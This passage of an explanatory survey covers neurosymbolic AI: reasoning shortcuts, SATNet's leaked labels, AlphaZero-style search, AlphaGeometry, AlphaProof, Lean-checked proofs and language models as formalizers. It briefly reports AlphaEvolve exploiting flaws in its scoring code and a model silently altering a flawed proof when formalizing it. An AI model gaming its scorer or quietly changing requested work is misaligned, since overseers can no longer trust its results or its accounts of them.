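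Explanations and formal checks also depend on the network using the symbols correctly. The car would report that it had stopped for a red light when it had stopped for a pedestrian. A proof that it always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is true would not show that it stops for actual pedestrians. This is easy to miss because a programmer who writes "pedestrian" in a rule expects the network to use the symbol that way.

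### How often networks take shortcuts

A shortcut may exist without any network learning it, so Marconato and colleagues measured how often trained networks learn one. They tested DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on two tasks, with every combination of symbols in the training data. For each method and task, they trained networks until 30 of them gave nearly perfect answers.

All the networks trained to tell whether three bits contain an odd number of ones learned shortcuts. In digit addition, 97% of the networks trained with DeepProbLog did so, along with 83% of those trained with semantic loss and 100% of those trained with Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers made the networks process each symbol separately, none learned shortcuts on either task with any method.

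Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out many combinations. In another test, the networks trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. A sum of 12 fits 4 and 8 but also 5 and 7, and no example combined an even digit with an odd one, so the networks could exchange the even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right. With semantic loss, their F<sub>1</sub> scores, which penalize both missed and false identifications, were 99.3% on the sums and 0.2% on the digits.

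Changing the method does not remove the problem. Probabilistic and fuzzy systems agree with ordinary logic when the network is certain of its symbols, so any fixed but wrong relabeling that satisfies the rules in one system also satisfies them in the others. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) adds that softening the rules usually preserves the shortcuts. However, the method can affect which solution training finds. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints in one matrix, and conclude from their experiments that such design choices are critical to avoiding shortcuts.

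### SATNet and the leaked labels

SATNet, presented in 2019, seemed to show that a network could learn symbols and rules together. It is a network layer based on MAXSAT, the problem of satisfying as many logical clauses as possible. It replaces true and false with continuous quantities, so gradients can pass through the layer. The clauses are also adjustable, so SATNet, unlike DeepProbLog, learns its rules from examples.

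SATNet's developers trained it on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles and tested it on 1,000. With typed digits, it solved 98.3% of the test boards. When the given digits were handwritten images that a second network had to read, it solved 63.2%. The developers put the theoretical limit for this visual version at 74.8%, because the second network read digits with 99.2% accuracy and a board had 36.2 given digits on average (0.992<sup>36.2</sup> ≈ 0.748).

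*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) found that training had leaked the digit labels to the network that reads the images. The loss compared SATNet's output with the whole completed board, including the cells whose digits were already given. This makes no difference when the digits are typed, because SATNet copies those cells unchanged, but when they are images, it gives the reading network the correct label for each one. In the successful runs, the reading network therefore first learned to recognize digits from the leaked labels, and SATNet then learned Sudoku.

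Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss. Accuracy stayed at 97.6% with typed digits but fell to zero with images. Even with the leak, eight of their ten runs failed completely, so the average was 11.9%. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, traced those failures to a bug in the gradient calculation and to the way the training signal reached the digit reader. The corrected version scored 66.5% with the leak but still zero without it.

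| System | With leaked labels | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet, as its developers reported | 63.2% | Not tested |
| SATNet, rerun by Chang and colleagues | 11.9% | 0% |
| SATNet, corrected by Topan and colleagues | 66.5% | 0% |
| SATNet with clustering first | Not applicable | 64.8% |
| Recurrent Transformer | Not applicable | 93.5% |

Topan and colleagues achieved the 64.8% by sorting the images into groups of similar shapes before training. This needs no labels, but it does not show which group contains the 3s, so the system learned that along with Sudoku. The grouping had to be at least about 88% accurate, and four of ten attempts fell short.

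The Recurrent Transformer, which Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) present in *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer*, is a neural network that repeatedly revises its predictions for every cell and uses no solver. It solved 93.5% of the original boards, well above the supposed limit of 74.8%. Topan and colleagues had already pointed out that this limit was not strict, because two equal digits in the same row reveal a misreading. The network also solved 75.6% of a harder set of visual puzzles with only 17 to 34 given digits, on which SATNet with clustering scored zero.

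An explicit symbolic part can still be useful. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) train a network to output a puzzle's constraints. An exact solver, which is not used during training, then finds the answer. The system solved all the hard typed puzzles in the test, and it can learn to read handwritten digits without labels for the given cells.

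SATNet's failure did not meet the formal definition of a reasoning shortcut, because a shortcut produces correct answers and SATNet gave no right answers. The labels also contained enough information to identify the digits. If a row has only one image, for example, the solution gives the other eight digits, so the image must show the ninth. A network can therefore fail to learn the right symbols either because the labels don't determine them, as with the swapped 0 and 1, or because training doesn't find them even though the labels determine them.

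### Finding shortcuts

Accuracy on the final answers cannot reveal a shortcut, so researchers have developed other tests. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a collection of tasks and tools for this purpose. According to the 2025 overview, their work showed that shortcuts affect a variety of tasks, including driving. One of the tools, countrss, estimates the number of shortcuts before training. It writes the conditions on a relabeling as a logical formula and counts the formula's solutions approximately to save time. It also relies on the assumption that the network processes each symbol separately.

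*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes one procedure that checks whether a task has any shortcuts and another that adds constraints until none remain. It attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For instance, if the digits run from 0 to 3 and every pair must add up to 3, replacing each digit *d* with 3 − *d* preserves the sum. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) builds on this approach and counts two shortcuts that differ only by such a symmetry as the same failure.

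The most direct test of a trained network is to compare its symbols with correct labels on a small sample. rsbench also measures collapse, the extent to which a network merges different symbols into one. Measuring collapse doesn't detect swapped symbols, because a network that exchanges 0 and 1 still distinguishes between them.

Without symbol labels, a developer can train several networks and compare the symbols they assign to the same inputs. If the networks' answers match but their symbols differ, at least some of them have learned shortcuts. Matching symbols are weaker evidence that the networks learned the right ones, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

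### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to label some of the symbols, but a few labels may not be enough. Marconato and colleagues tried this and two cheaper measures on the task with only even or only odd pairs. One was a reconstruction penalty, which requires the system to recreate each image from its symbols and some information about handwriting style. The other was an entropy term, which encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often. These are the F<sub>1</sub> scores for the digits:

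| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Some digit labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

No single remedy solved the problem for any method, and even combinations did little for semantic loss. Reconstruction needs no labels, but it requires a second network to recreate the images, which is difficult when they are complex. It discourages the first network from giving two digits the same symbol, because the second could not then determine which to draw, but both digits can still be recreated if their symbols are swapped. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) gives an example of a shortcut that reconstruction does not prevent. The entropy term can do harm when some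 symbols are rarer than others.

Training on several tasks at once worked much better. In a small test with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog scored 0% on the digits when it learned from sums and 37.6% when it learned from products. When it learned from both, it scored 99.8%, and the other two methods also exceeded 98%. With two tasks, a wrong reading of the digits goes uncorrected only if it satisfies both rules. The drawback is that someone must find a second task that uses the same symbols and collect answers for it.

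Real driving scenes were harder. The system had to choose among four actions using 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as whether the road is clear:

| Training | Score on actions | Score on symbols |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| With the entropy term | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| With symbol labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| With both | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Symbols trained separately, then fixed | 64.8% | 60.3% |

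Training with symbol labels greatly improved the learned symbols but slightly worsened the choice of action. Labeling took a lot of work, with 21 symbols to mark in each scene, and some labels were wrong. Many scenes lacked labels for the symbols that justify a left turn, and no version of DeepProbLog learned those symbols properly. Marconato and colleagues also tested a neural model that had symbol labels but no logic program. It scored 70.8% on actions and 62.1% on symbols, so here the logic program guaranteed that actions obey the safety rules but did not improve accuracy.

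Newer methods try to learn more from very few labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labeled image per digit as a prototype and favors interpretations in which each of the other images resembles the prototype of the digit assigned to it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also relies on prototypes. Labeling ten images takes very little effort, but the approach depends on images of the same symbol looking alike, which is more plausible for digits than for the many different things that can block a road.

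Using a network already trained to read the symbols avoids the problem, if one is available. *Casper* (2026) describes a pipeline for SATNet's boards in which a separate network reads the digits. A learned solver completes the board, and a further step adjusts the solver's probabilities to prevent repeated digits in any row, column or box. The pipeline recovered from almost 95% of the digit reader's errors. The rules are needed only to correct the reader's occasional mistakes, not to teach it the digits.

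If the right symbols remain unknown, a system can at least report its uncertainty. Suppose the training label shows only that two binary digits differ, not which one is the 1. The readings 01 and 10 should then each get a probability of 0.5. A network that treats the digits as independent cannot express this. If it gives each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1, all four combinations get a probability of 0.25, including 00 and 11, which contradict the label. Training therefore pushes the network toward putting all the probability on either 01 or 10. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the same effect in general terms and aims to give equal probability to all readings that the data cannot distinguish.

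One method for this problem, BEARS, averages several networks that have learned different readings. This multiplies the compute needed for training and does not find the correct reading, but it shows people which symbols need labels.

### Correct symbols and new problems

Many researchers have assumed that a system with correctly grounded symbols will be able to combine them in new ways. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested this with visual logic puzzles. They compared a Logic Tensor Network that goes from image to solution in one step with a version that reasons in several steps. The second version repeatedly adjusts its probabilities for each cell to fit the rules better, and its training rewards progress at every step. Both read about 95% of the training digits correctly, but they differed greatly on new kinds of puzzles:

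| Test | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9, after training on 0 to 4 | 8% | 62% |
| New arithmetic constraints | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles, after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient, and that reasoning needs its own training objective. Their results support the claim that grounding is not sufficient, at least for these puzzles. The evidence for a separate objective is weaker, because the two systems also differ in structure and the tests were small, with 50 puzzles in the first. A version given the correct symbols satisfied the constraints less well (0.45) than the one that had to read them (0.76). Shahid and Rothe suspect that practice with uncertain readings made the reasoning more robust.

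The test with new digits also shows that some rules require little grounding. The multi-step system correctly identified almost none of the digits from 5 to 9, yet it solved 31 of the 50 puzzles. A Sudoku solver only has to tell the digits apart, but a puzzle with sums or products also requires their values.

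## How well do neural networks and exact search work together in games and mathematics?

Chess, Go and formal mathematics avoid the grounding problem because the program receives the exact position or statement as symbols. The difficulty is the number of possibilities. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, ways to play the next six moves. Go has around 250 legal moves per position, so there are about 240 trillion ways to play the next six.

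In guided search, a neural network identifies promising moves and estimates who is ahead. An ordinary program applies the rules exactly and records what the search has found.

### How AlphaZero decides what to examine

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo made this design famous in 2016 by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, while its successor AlphaZero learns Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules and games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe AlphaZero in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*.

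AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, along with a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Before each move, the program builds a tree of positions by repeating these steps hundreds of times:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
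2. The rules of the game determine which moves are legal there.
3. The network evaluates the new position.
4. The program adds that value to the running average for every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

The score of a move *a* is:

*Q*(*a*) + *C* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the move's average value so far, and *P*(*a*) is the probability the network assigned to it. *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *N* is the total for all moves. *C* controls how much the search explores, starting at 1.25 and growing very slowly.

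Suppose that the search has made 100 visits, so √*N* is 10:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 7.5 / 81 = 0.09 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 3.75 / 20 = 0.19 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.50 | 1.25 / 2 = 0.63 | 0.13 |

The search examines B next, although A has the better average, because it has tried B much less often. If B still looks worse, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to A. If B proves strong, its average rises and the search visits it more often, even though the network rated A higher. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

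### How the search trains the network

The visit counts also serve as training targets. In the example, the search gave A 80% of its visits, B 19% and C 1%, while the network had given them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search examined what happens after each move, so its figures are usually better than the network's first guess. Training moves the network toward them. It also moves the network's value for the position toward the final result of the game, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss function is:

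*L* = (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>*a*</sub> ln *p<sub>a</sub>*

Here *z* is the result and *v* is the value the network predicted. For each move *a*, π<sub>*a*</sub> is the move's share of the visits and *p<sub>a</sub>* is the probability the network gave it.

The gradient for each move's score inside the network is *p<sub>a</sub>* − π<sub>*a*</sub>. This is −0.20 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.09 for C, so gradient descent raises A's score and lowers the other two. DeepProbLog has to carry its gradient back through a circuit built from the rules, but AlphaZero needs no gradient through the rules of chess because the search only supplies numbers for the network to predict. A better network then improves the next search, which produces better targets.

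AlphaZero ran 800 search passes for each move in its practice games. After nine hours of training on chess, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess program, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

### How much strength search adds

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of removing search in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. They tested AlphaGo Zero, a version for Go alone, on a rating scale where a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games:

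| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| The AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating fell by 2,130 points, to slightly below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search. The drop understates how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength, because the network had been trained on the results of millions of searches.

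Later networks play much better without search, but they still learn from it. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network with 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million games. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people online. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2,299, while Stockfish was rated 2,706 with a twentieth of a second per position. These results suggest that a network can learn much, but not all, of what search finds.

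### Stockfish's small network

Stockfish uses a much smaller network than AlphaZero and searches far more positions. It mainly uses alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already available. For decades, chess programs of this kind evaluated positions with handwritten formulas for factors such as material and king safety. In September 2020, Stockfish 12 added a neural network for this purpose.

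The network has to be very fast, because Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor. In the first version, each input stood for one combination of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square. There were about 41,000 inputs for each side, but at most 30 could be active at once, one for each piece other than the kings. The first layer stored a list of 256 numbers for each input and added together the lists for the active inputs. The remaining layers were very small.

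Most moves change only two inputs, one for the square a piece leaves and one for the square where it lands. Stockfish therefore keeps the previous sums, subtracts one set of 256 numbers and adds another, instead of adding up as many as 30 sets again. It recalculates a side's sums in full only when that side's king moves. Developers call the design NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

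Stockfish's own search produced the neural network's training data by evaluating millions of positions. According to the developers, Stockfish 12 typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 11 as it lost. In 2024 they removed the last of the handwritten evaluation but kept the search.

### AlphaGeometry's loop

Many geometry problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, require a point or line that the problem does not mention. A solver can deduce facts about the existing diagram by fixed rules, but there are endless ways to add to it. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, gives that choice to a small language model:

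1. A deduction engine applies the rules of geometry until it finds no new facts. An algebra routine derives further relations among angles, lengths and ratios.
2. If the new facts include the goal, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, the language model proposes a construction, such as a midpoint, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram.

For example, suppose the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. At first, the engine fails to find a proof. The language model then adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the two angles are equal. An unhelpful construction would have wasted time, but it could not have led to a false proof, because the engine makes every deduction.

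To train the model, Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams and ran the engine on them, which produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, none of them written by people. They traced each theorem back to the facts needed to prove it. If the proof used a point that the theorem did not mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. About 9 million of the proofs contained such a point.

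They tested the system and several reduced versions on 30 olympiad problems:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Deduction rules alone | 7 |
| Deduction rules and algebra | 14 |
| The same, with constructions from GPT-4, a general language model | 15 |
| The same, with handwritten rules for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average human gold medalist | 25.9 |

The algebra routine doubled the number of solved problems without a neural network. AlphaGeometry's language model then added 11 more, while handwritten rules added 4 and GPT-4 added 1. The training data evidently mattered more than general language ability.

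### Geometry without a neural network

Later work weakened the case that a network was necessary. Wu's method, an older symbolic technique, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows from them. Trinh and colleagues credited it with solving 10 of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists and AlphaGeometry to Outperform Gold Medalists at IMO Geometry* (2024), Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues found that it solved 15. Adding deduction and the algebra of angles, ratios and distances raised the total to 21, on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27, so each could solve problems that the other could not.

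*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), by Duan, Liang and colleagues, describes a system that runs without a neural network and chooses constructions using handwritten rules. It solved 28 of the 30 problems. Even when it added points at random, it performed at the level of a silver medalist. A good first guess matters less because the deduction engine is fast enough to try many diagrams.

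The 30 problems are a small test and had been public for more than a year, so a difference of three problems is weak evidence that handwritten rules are better in general. AlphaGeometry had also improved, with its second version solving 42 of 50 olympiad problems, up from 27 for the first (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*). Still, symbolic-only systems came close to the original AlphaGeometry within months and passed it within two years. Geometry suits them unusually well because a few dozen rules and some algebra cover most of what a proof needs, unlike in most of mathematics.

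### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, applies AlphaZero's approach to proofs in Lean. A person writing a Lean proof enters commands called tactics that change what remains to be proved. One tactic might simplify an equation, and another might split a claim about all whole numbers into a first case and a step from each number to the next. Lean either carries out the tactic or rejects it. Writing a proof is therefore like playing a one-player game in which the statements left to prove are the position, the tactics are the moves, and the player wins when nothing is left to prove.

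AlphaProof's network generates promising proof tactics as text because the possible tactics, unlike the legal moves in a chess position, are unlimited. When a tactic splits a goal, the search has to prove every part.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof's network was trained. The network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. That was far too few for practice on AlphaZero's scale, so the team had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several ways, which produced some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and the network learned from every attempt that Lean accepted.

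Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm during training because AlphaProof could still practice on the mistranslated problems. At a competition, a mistranslation would mean solving the wrong problem, so people translated the 2024 olympiad problems by hand.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems. It spent much of that time creating easier and harder variants of the problem and training on them.

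Lean contributed to discovery here by supplying the signal that the network learned from, and it also guaranteed that the final proofs were correct. Chiatti and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only the output. Anyone can check an AlphaProof proof, but the system cannot explain why it chose a particular lemma (an intermediate result).

### AlphaEvolve

For some problems, a program can score an answer without a formal proof. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) introduce in *AlphaEvolve*, uses language models to improve programs against such a score:

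1. People supply a starting program and a scoring program.
2. The system selects some earlier programs and puts them, with their scores, into a language model's input.
3. The model writes changes to one of them.
4. The scoring program runs the result, and the system saves it if it is promising.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The textbook method needs 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice to 4 by 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve also found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11-dimensional space, one more than the previous record. A computer can verify the arrangement by calculating distances, but this does not prove that 594 spheres are impossible.

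Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three quarters and beat it in about a fifth. It has tight run-time coupling, because its parts interact constantly while it works on a problem, but no training coupling, because the scores do not change the language model's weights. The model's proposals improve only because its input includes earlier programs.

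The scoring program has to be strict. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it was good at exploiting flaws in the scoring code, such as a tolerance for rounding errors. Checking proofs in Lean leaves fewer such flaws to exploit.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year after AlphaProof missed a gold medal by one point, two systems reached gold-medal scores without a proof assistant. At the 2025 olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. Both received the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limits. Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's.

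This is strong evidence that a model does not need Lean while it solves olympiad problems, but it is weaker evidence about training. Google said it had used theorem-proving data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts, and neither company published enough detail to rule out a role for symbolic checkers in training.

Systems that used Lean kept pace. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five of the 2025 problems, planning its proofs partly in ordinary language and then giving them in Lean. According to the timeline on Lean's website, Axiom's AxiomProver solved 8 of 12 problems during the Putnam competition for university students. By October 2026, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) described AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

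### The Lean proofs of 2026

In the fall of 2026, language-model agents wrote Lean proofs of results far beyond olympiad level. Several of these results concern blowup, in which a smooth fluid flow develops infinite speeds in a finite time. The Euler equations describe fluids without internal friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids with it.

| Result | Released in 2026 | Proof for human readers |
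|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September | Yes, from the 1990s |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | September | Yes, though it differs from the Lean proof |
| Euler blowup without an outside force | November | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force | November | Yes, but it needs rewriting |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | November | No |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents its Navier–Stokes proof, which uses an outside force. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the same questions, and in September they released proofs for the Euler equations and others, also with an outside force. Tao (2026) explains their strategy, which is to start with one flow and repeatedly add small, fast ripples. The existing flow amplifies the ripples until they dominate, and then the next round can begin.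 The argument had significant AI input, and they had formalized it in Lean.

Their November result for Navier–Stokes is stronger because it needs no outside force. It combines numerical and exact work. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

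### How much did Lean help to find the proofs?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the clearest case, because mathematicians already had a proof. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, identifies the source as a 1995 exposition of the original argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Anthropic's model had to fill in a huge number of details, and Lean could reject any invalid step. The mathematical idea was 30 years old, and Lean made the proof more certain.

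OpenAI's models also found many results without a complete formal proof. In October 2026 the company released 722 mathematics papers, only about 45% of them with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Authors have since retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code because of a sign error. That is a small share, but mathematicians had had only a few weeks to look for mistakes.

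Formalization seems to have been a separate stage in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, puts the time it took at 17 hours and compares this with an older estimate of 40 hours for a person to formalize one textbook page. If those figures are roughly right, formal verification has become fast enough to add to a finished argument.

The Riemann proof is harder to judge. According to Alpöge's account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the work took months of expert guidance, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.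 In these accounts, the ideas came from a mathematician and a language model, not from Lean.

But Lean probably made such a long argument possible. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Suppose a proof has 100,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.9999<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. A checker that catches each error immediately lets the model fix the step before building on it. Lean can therefore help discovery without suggesting any ideas. To measure how much it helps, researchers would have to give the same model the same problem with and without Lean, as Trinh and colleagues did with the parts of AlphaGeometry.

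### What does a Lean check make certain?

A successful check makes it almost certain that the formal statement is true. A small doubt about Lean itself remains because it had a bug in 2026 that could have let it accept a false proof. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities reduced this doubt by including two checkers that provably cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

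To show how a formal statement can differ from the intended one, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who wrote the Xena post, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem with a mistake in it:

for all whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* ≠ *c<sup>n</sup>*

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so this statement is false. An expert can spot the error at once. A similar error would be much harder to spot in Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, where about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of them.

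The formal theorem may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that it covered more.

Even when the theorem matches, the written proof can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use the claim that

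*p*(*x*) = *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They wrote a false proof that factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. At *x* = 0 this gives −1, but *p*(0) is 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, the model silently used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but Lean never checked the argument that they had written.

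Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives up to a given order using another function's derivatives up to four orders higher. The corresponding Lean proof needs five orders higher, so its result is weaker. This does not affect the main theorem, which Lean checked, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that readers who want to rely on its intermediate results still have to check them.

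Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems, but its second version still depends on 13 unproved hypotheses. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length, which leaves mathematicians far less to read. They could cut so much so quickly because Lean can confirm that a rewritten proof still proves the same theorem. All six checkers accepted the shortened proof within five hours.

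## What does a language model gain from an external solver?

The proofs in the last section began with exact statements or with translations that experts had checked. Most problems are written in ordinary sentences, which a solver cannot read. The simplest remedy is formalization, a loose coupling in which a language model translates the problem into a language the solver accepts, the solver finds an answer, and the model puts that answer back into words.

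The solver searches without slips of logic, but only through the problem it receives, so everything depends on the translation.

### A meeting for two people

Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet for one hour on Monday. If *s* is the hour at which the meeting starts, it ends at *s* + 1. To avoid a busy period, it must end by the time the period begins, or start once the period is over. A language model might translate their request like this:

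| Request | Constraint | Start times still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Start on the hour, from 9:00 to 16:00 | 9 ≤ *s* ≤ 16 | 9 to 16 |
| Ann is busy from 9:00 to 12:00 | *s* + 1 ≤ 9 or *s* ≥ 12 | 12 to 16 |
| Ann is busy from 13:00 to 15:00 | *s* + 1 ≤ 13 or *s* ≥ 15 | 12, 15, 16 |
| Ben is busy from 12:00 to 13:00 | *s* + 1 ≤ 12 or *s* ≥ 13 | 15, 16 |
| Ben leaves at 16:00 | *s* + 1 ≤ 16 | 15 |

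The solver returns *s* = 15, and the model writes that Ann and Ben can meet from 3 to 4 in the afternoon.

Suppose the model applies Ben's limit to the start of the meeting instead of its end and writes the last constraint as *s* ≤ 16. Both 15 and 16 then satisfy the constraints, and the solver may return either. If it returns 16, the meeting starts just as Ben leaves. The solver cannot detect the mistake, because 16 satisfies every constraint it received. If the model instead makes the constraint too strict by writing *s* + 1 ≤ 15, the mistake is easier to catch, because the solver reports that there is no solution and the model can then recheck its constraints.

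Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found many errors of this kind. They had language models write programs for scheduling problems and logic puzzles, and let them revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no plan. Revision fixed most of those failures, but the models did not revise programs that returned a wrong plan. In 80 programs that the researchers examined by hand, most of the errors in meaning were wrongly stated constraints, including a start time that a model had treated as an end time.

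If a puzzle should have exactly one solution, a system can use the solver to check for a second, which would expose the mistake about Ben. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test on logic puzzles. The test doesn't help with everyday scheduling, where several times may suit everyone.

### The first systems

Four systems from the early 2020s established the design. They differ mainly in what the language model writes:

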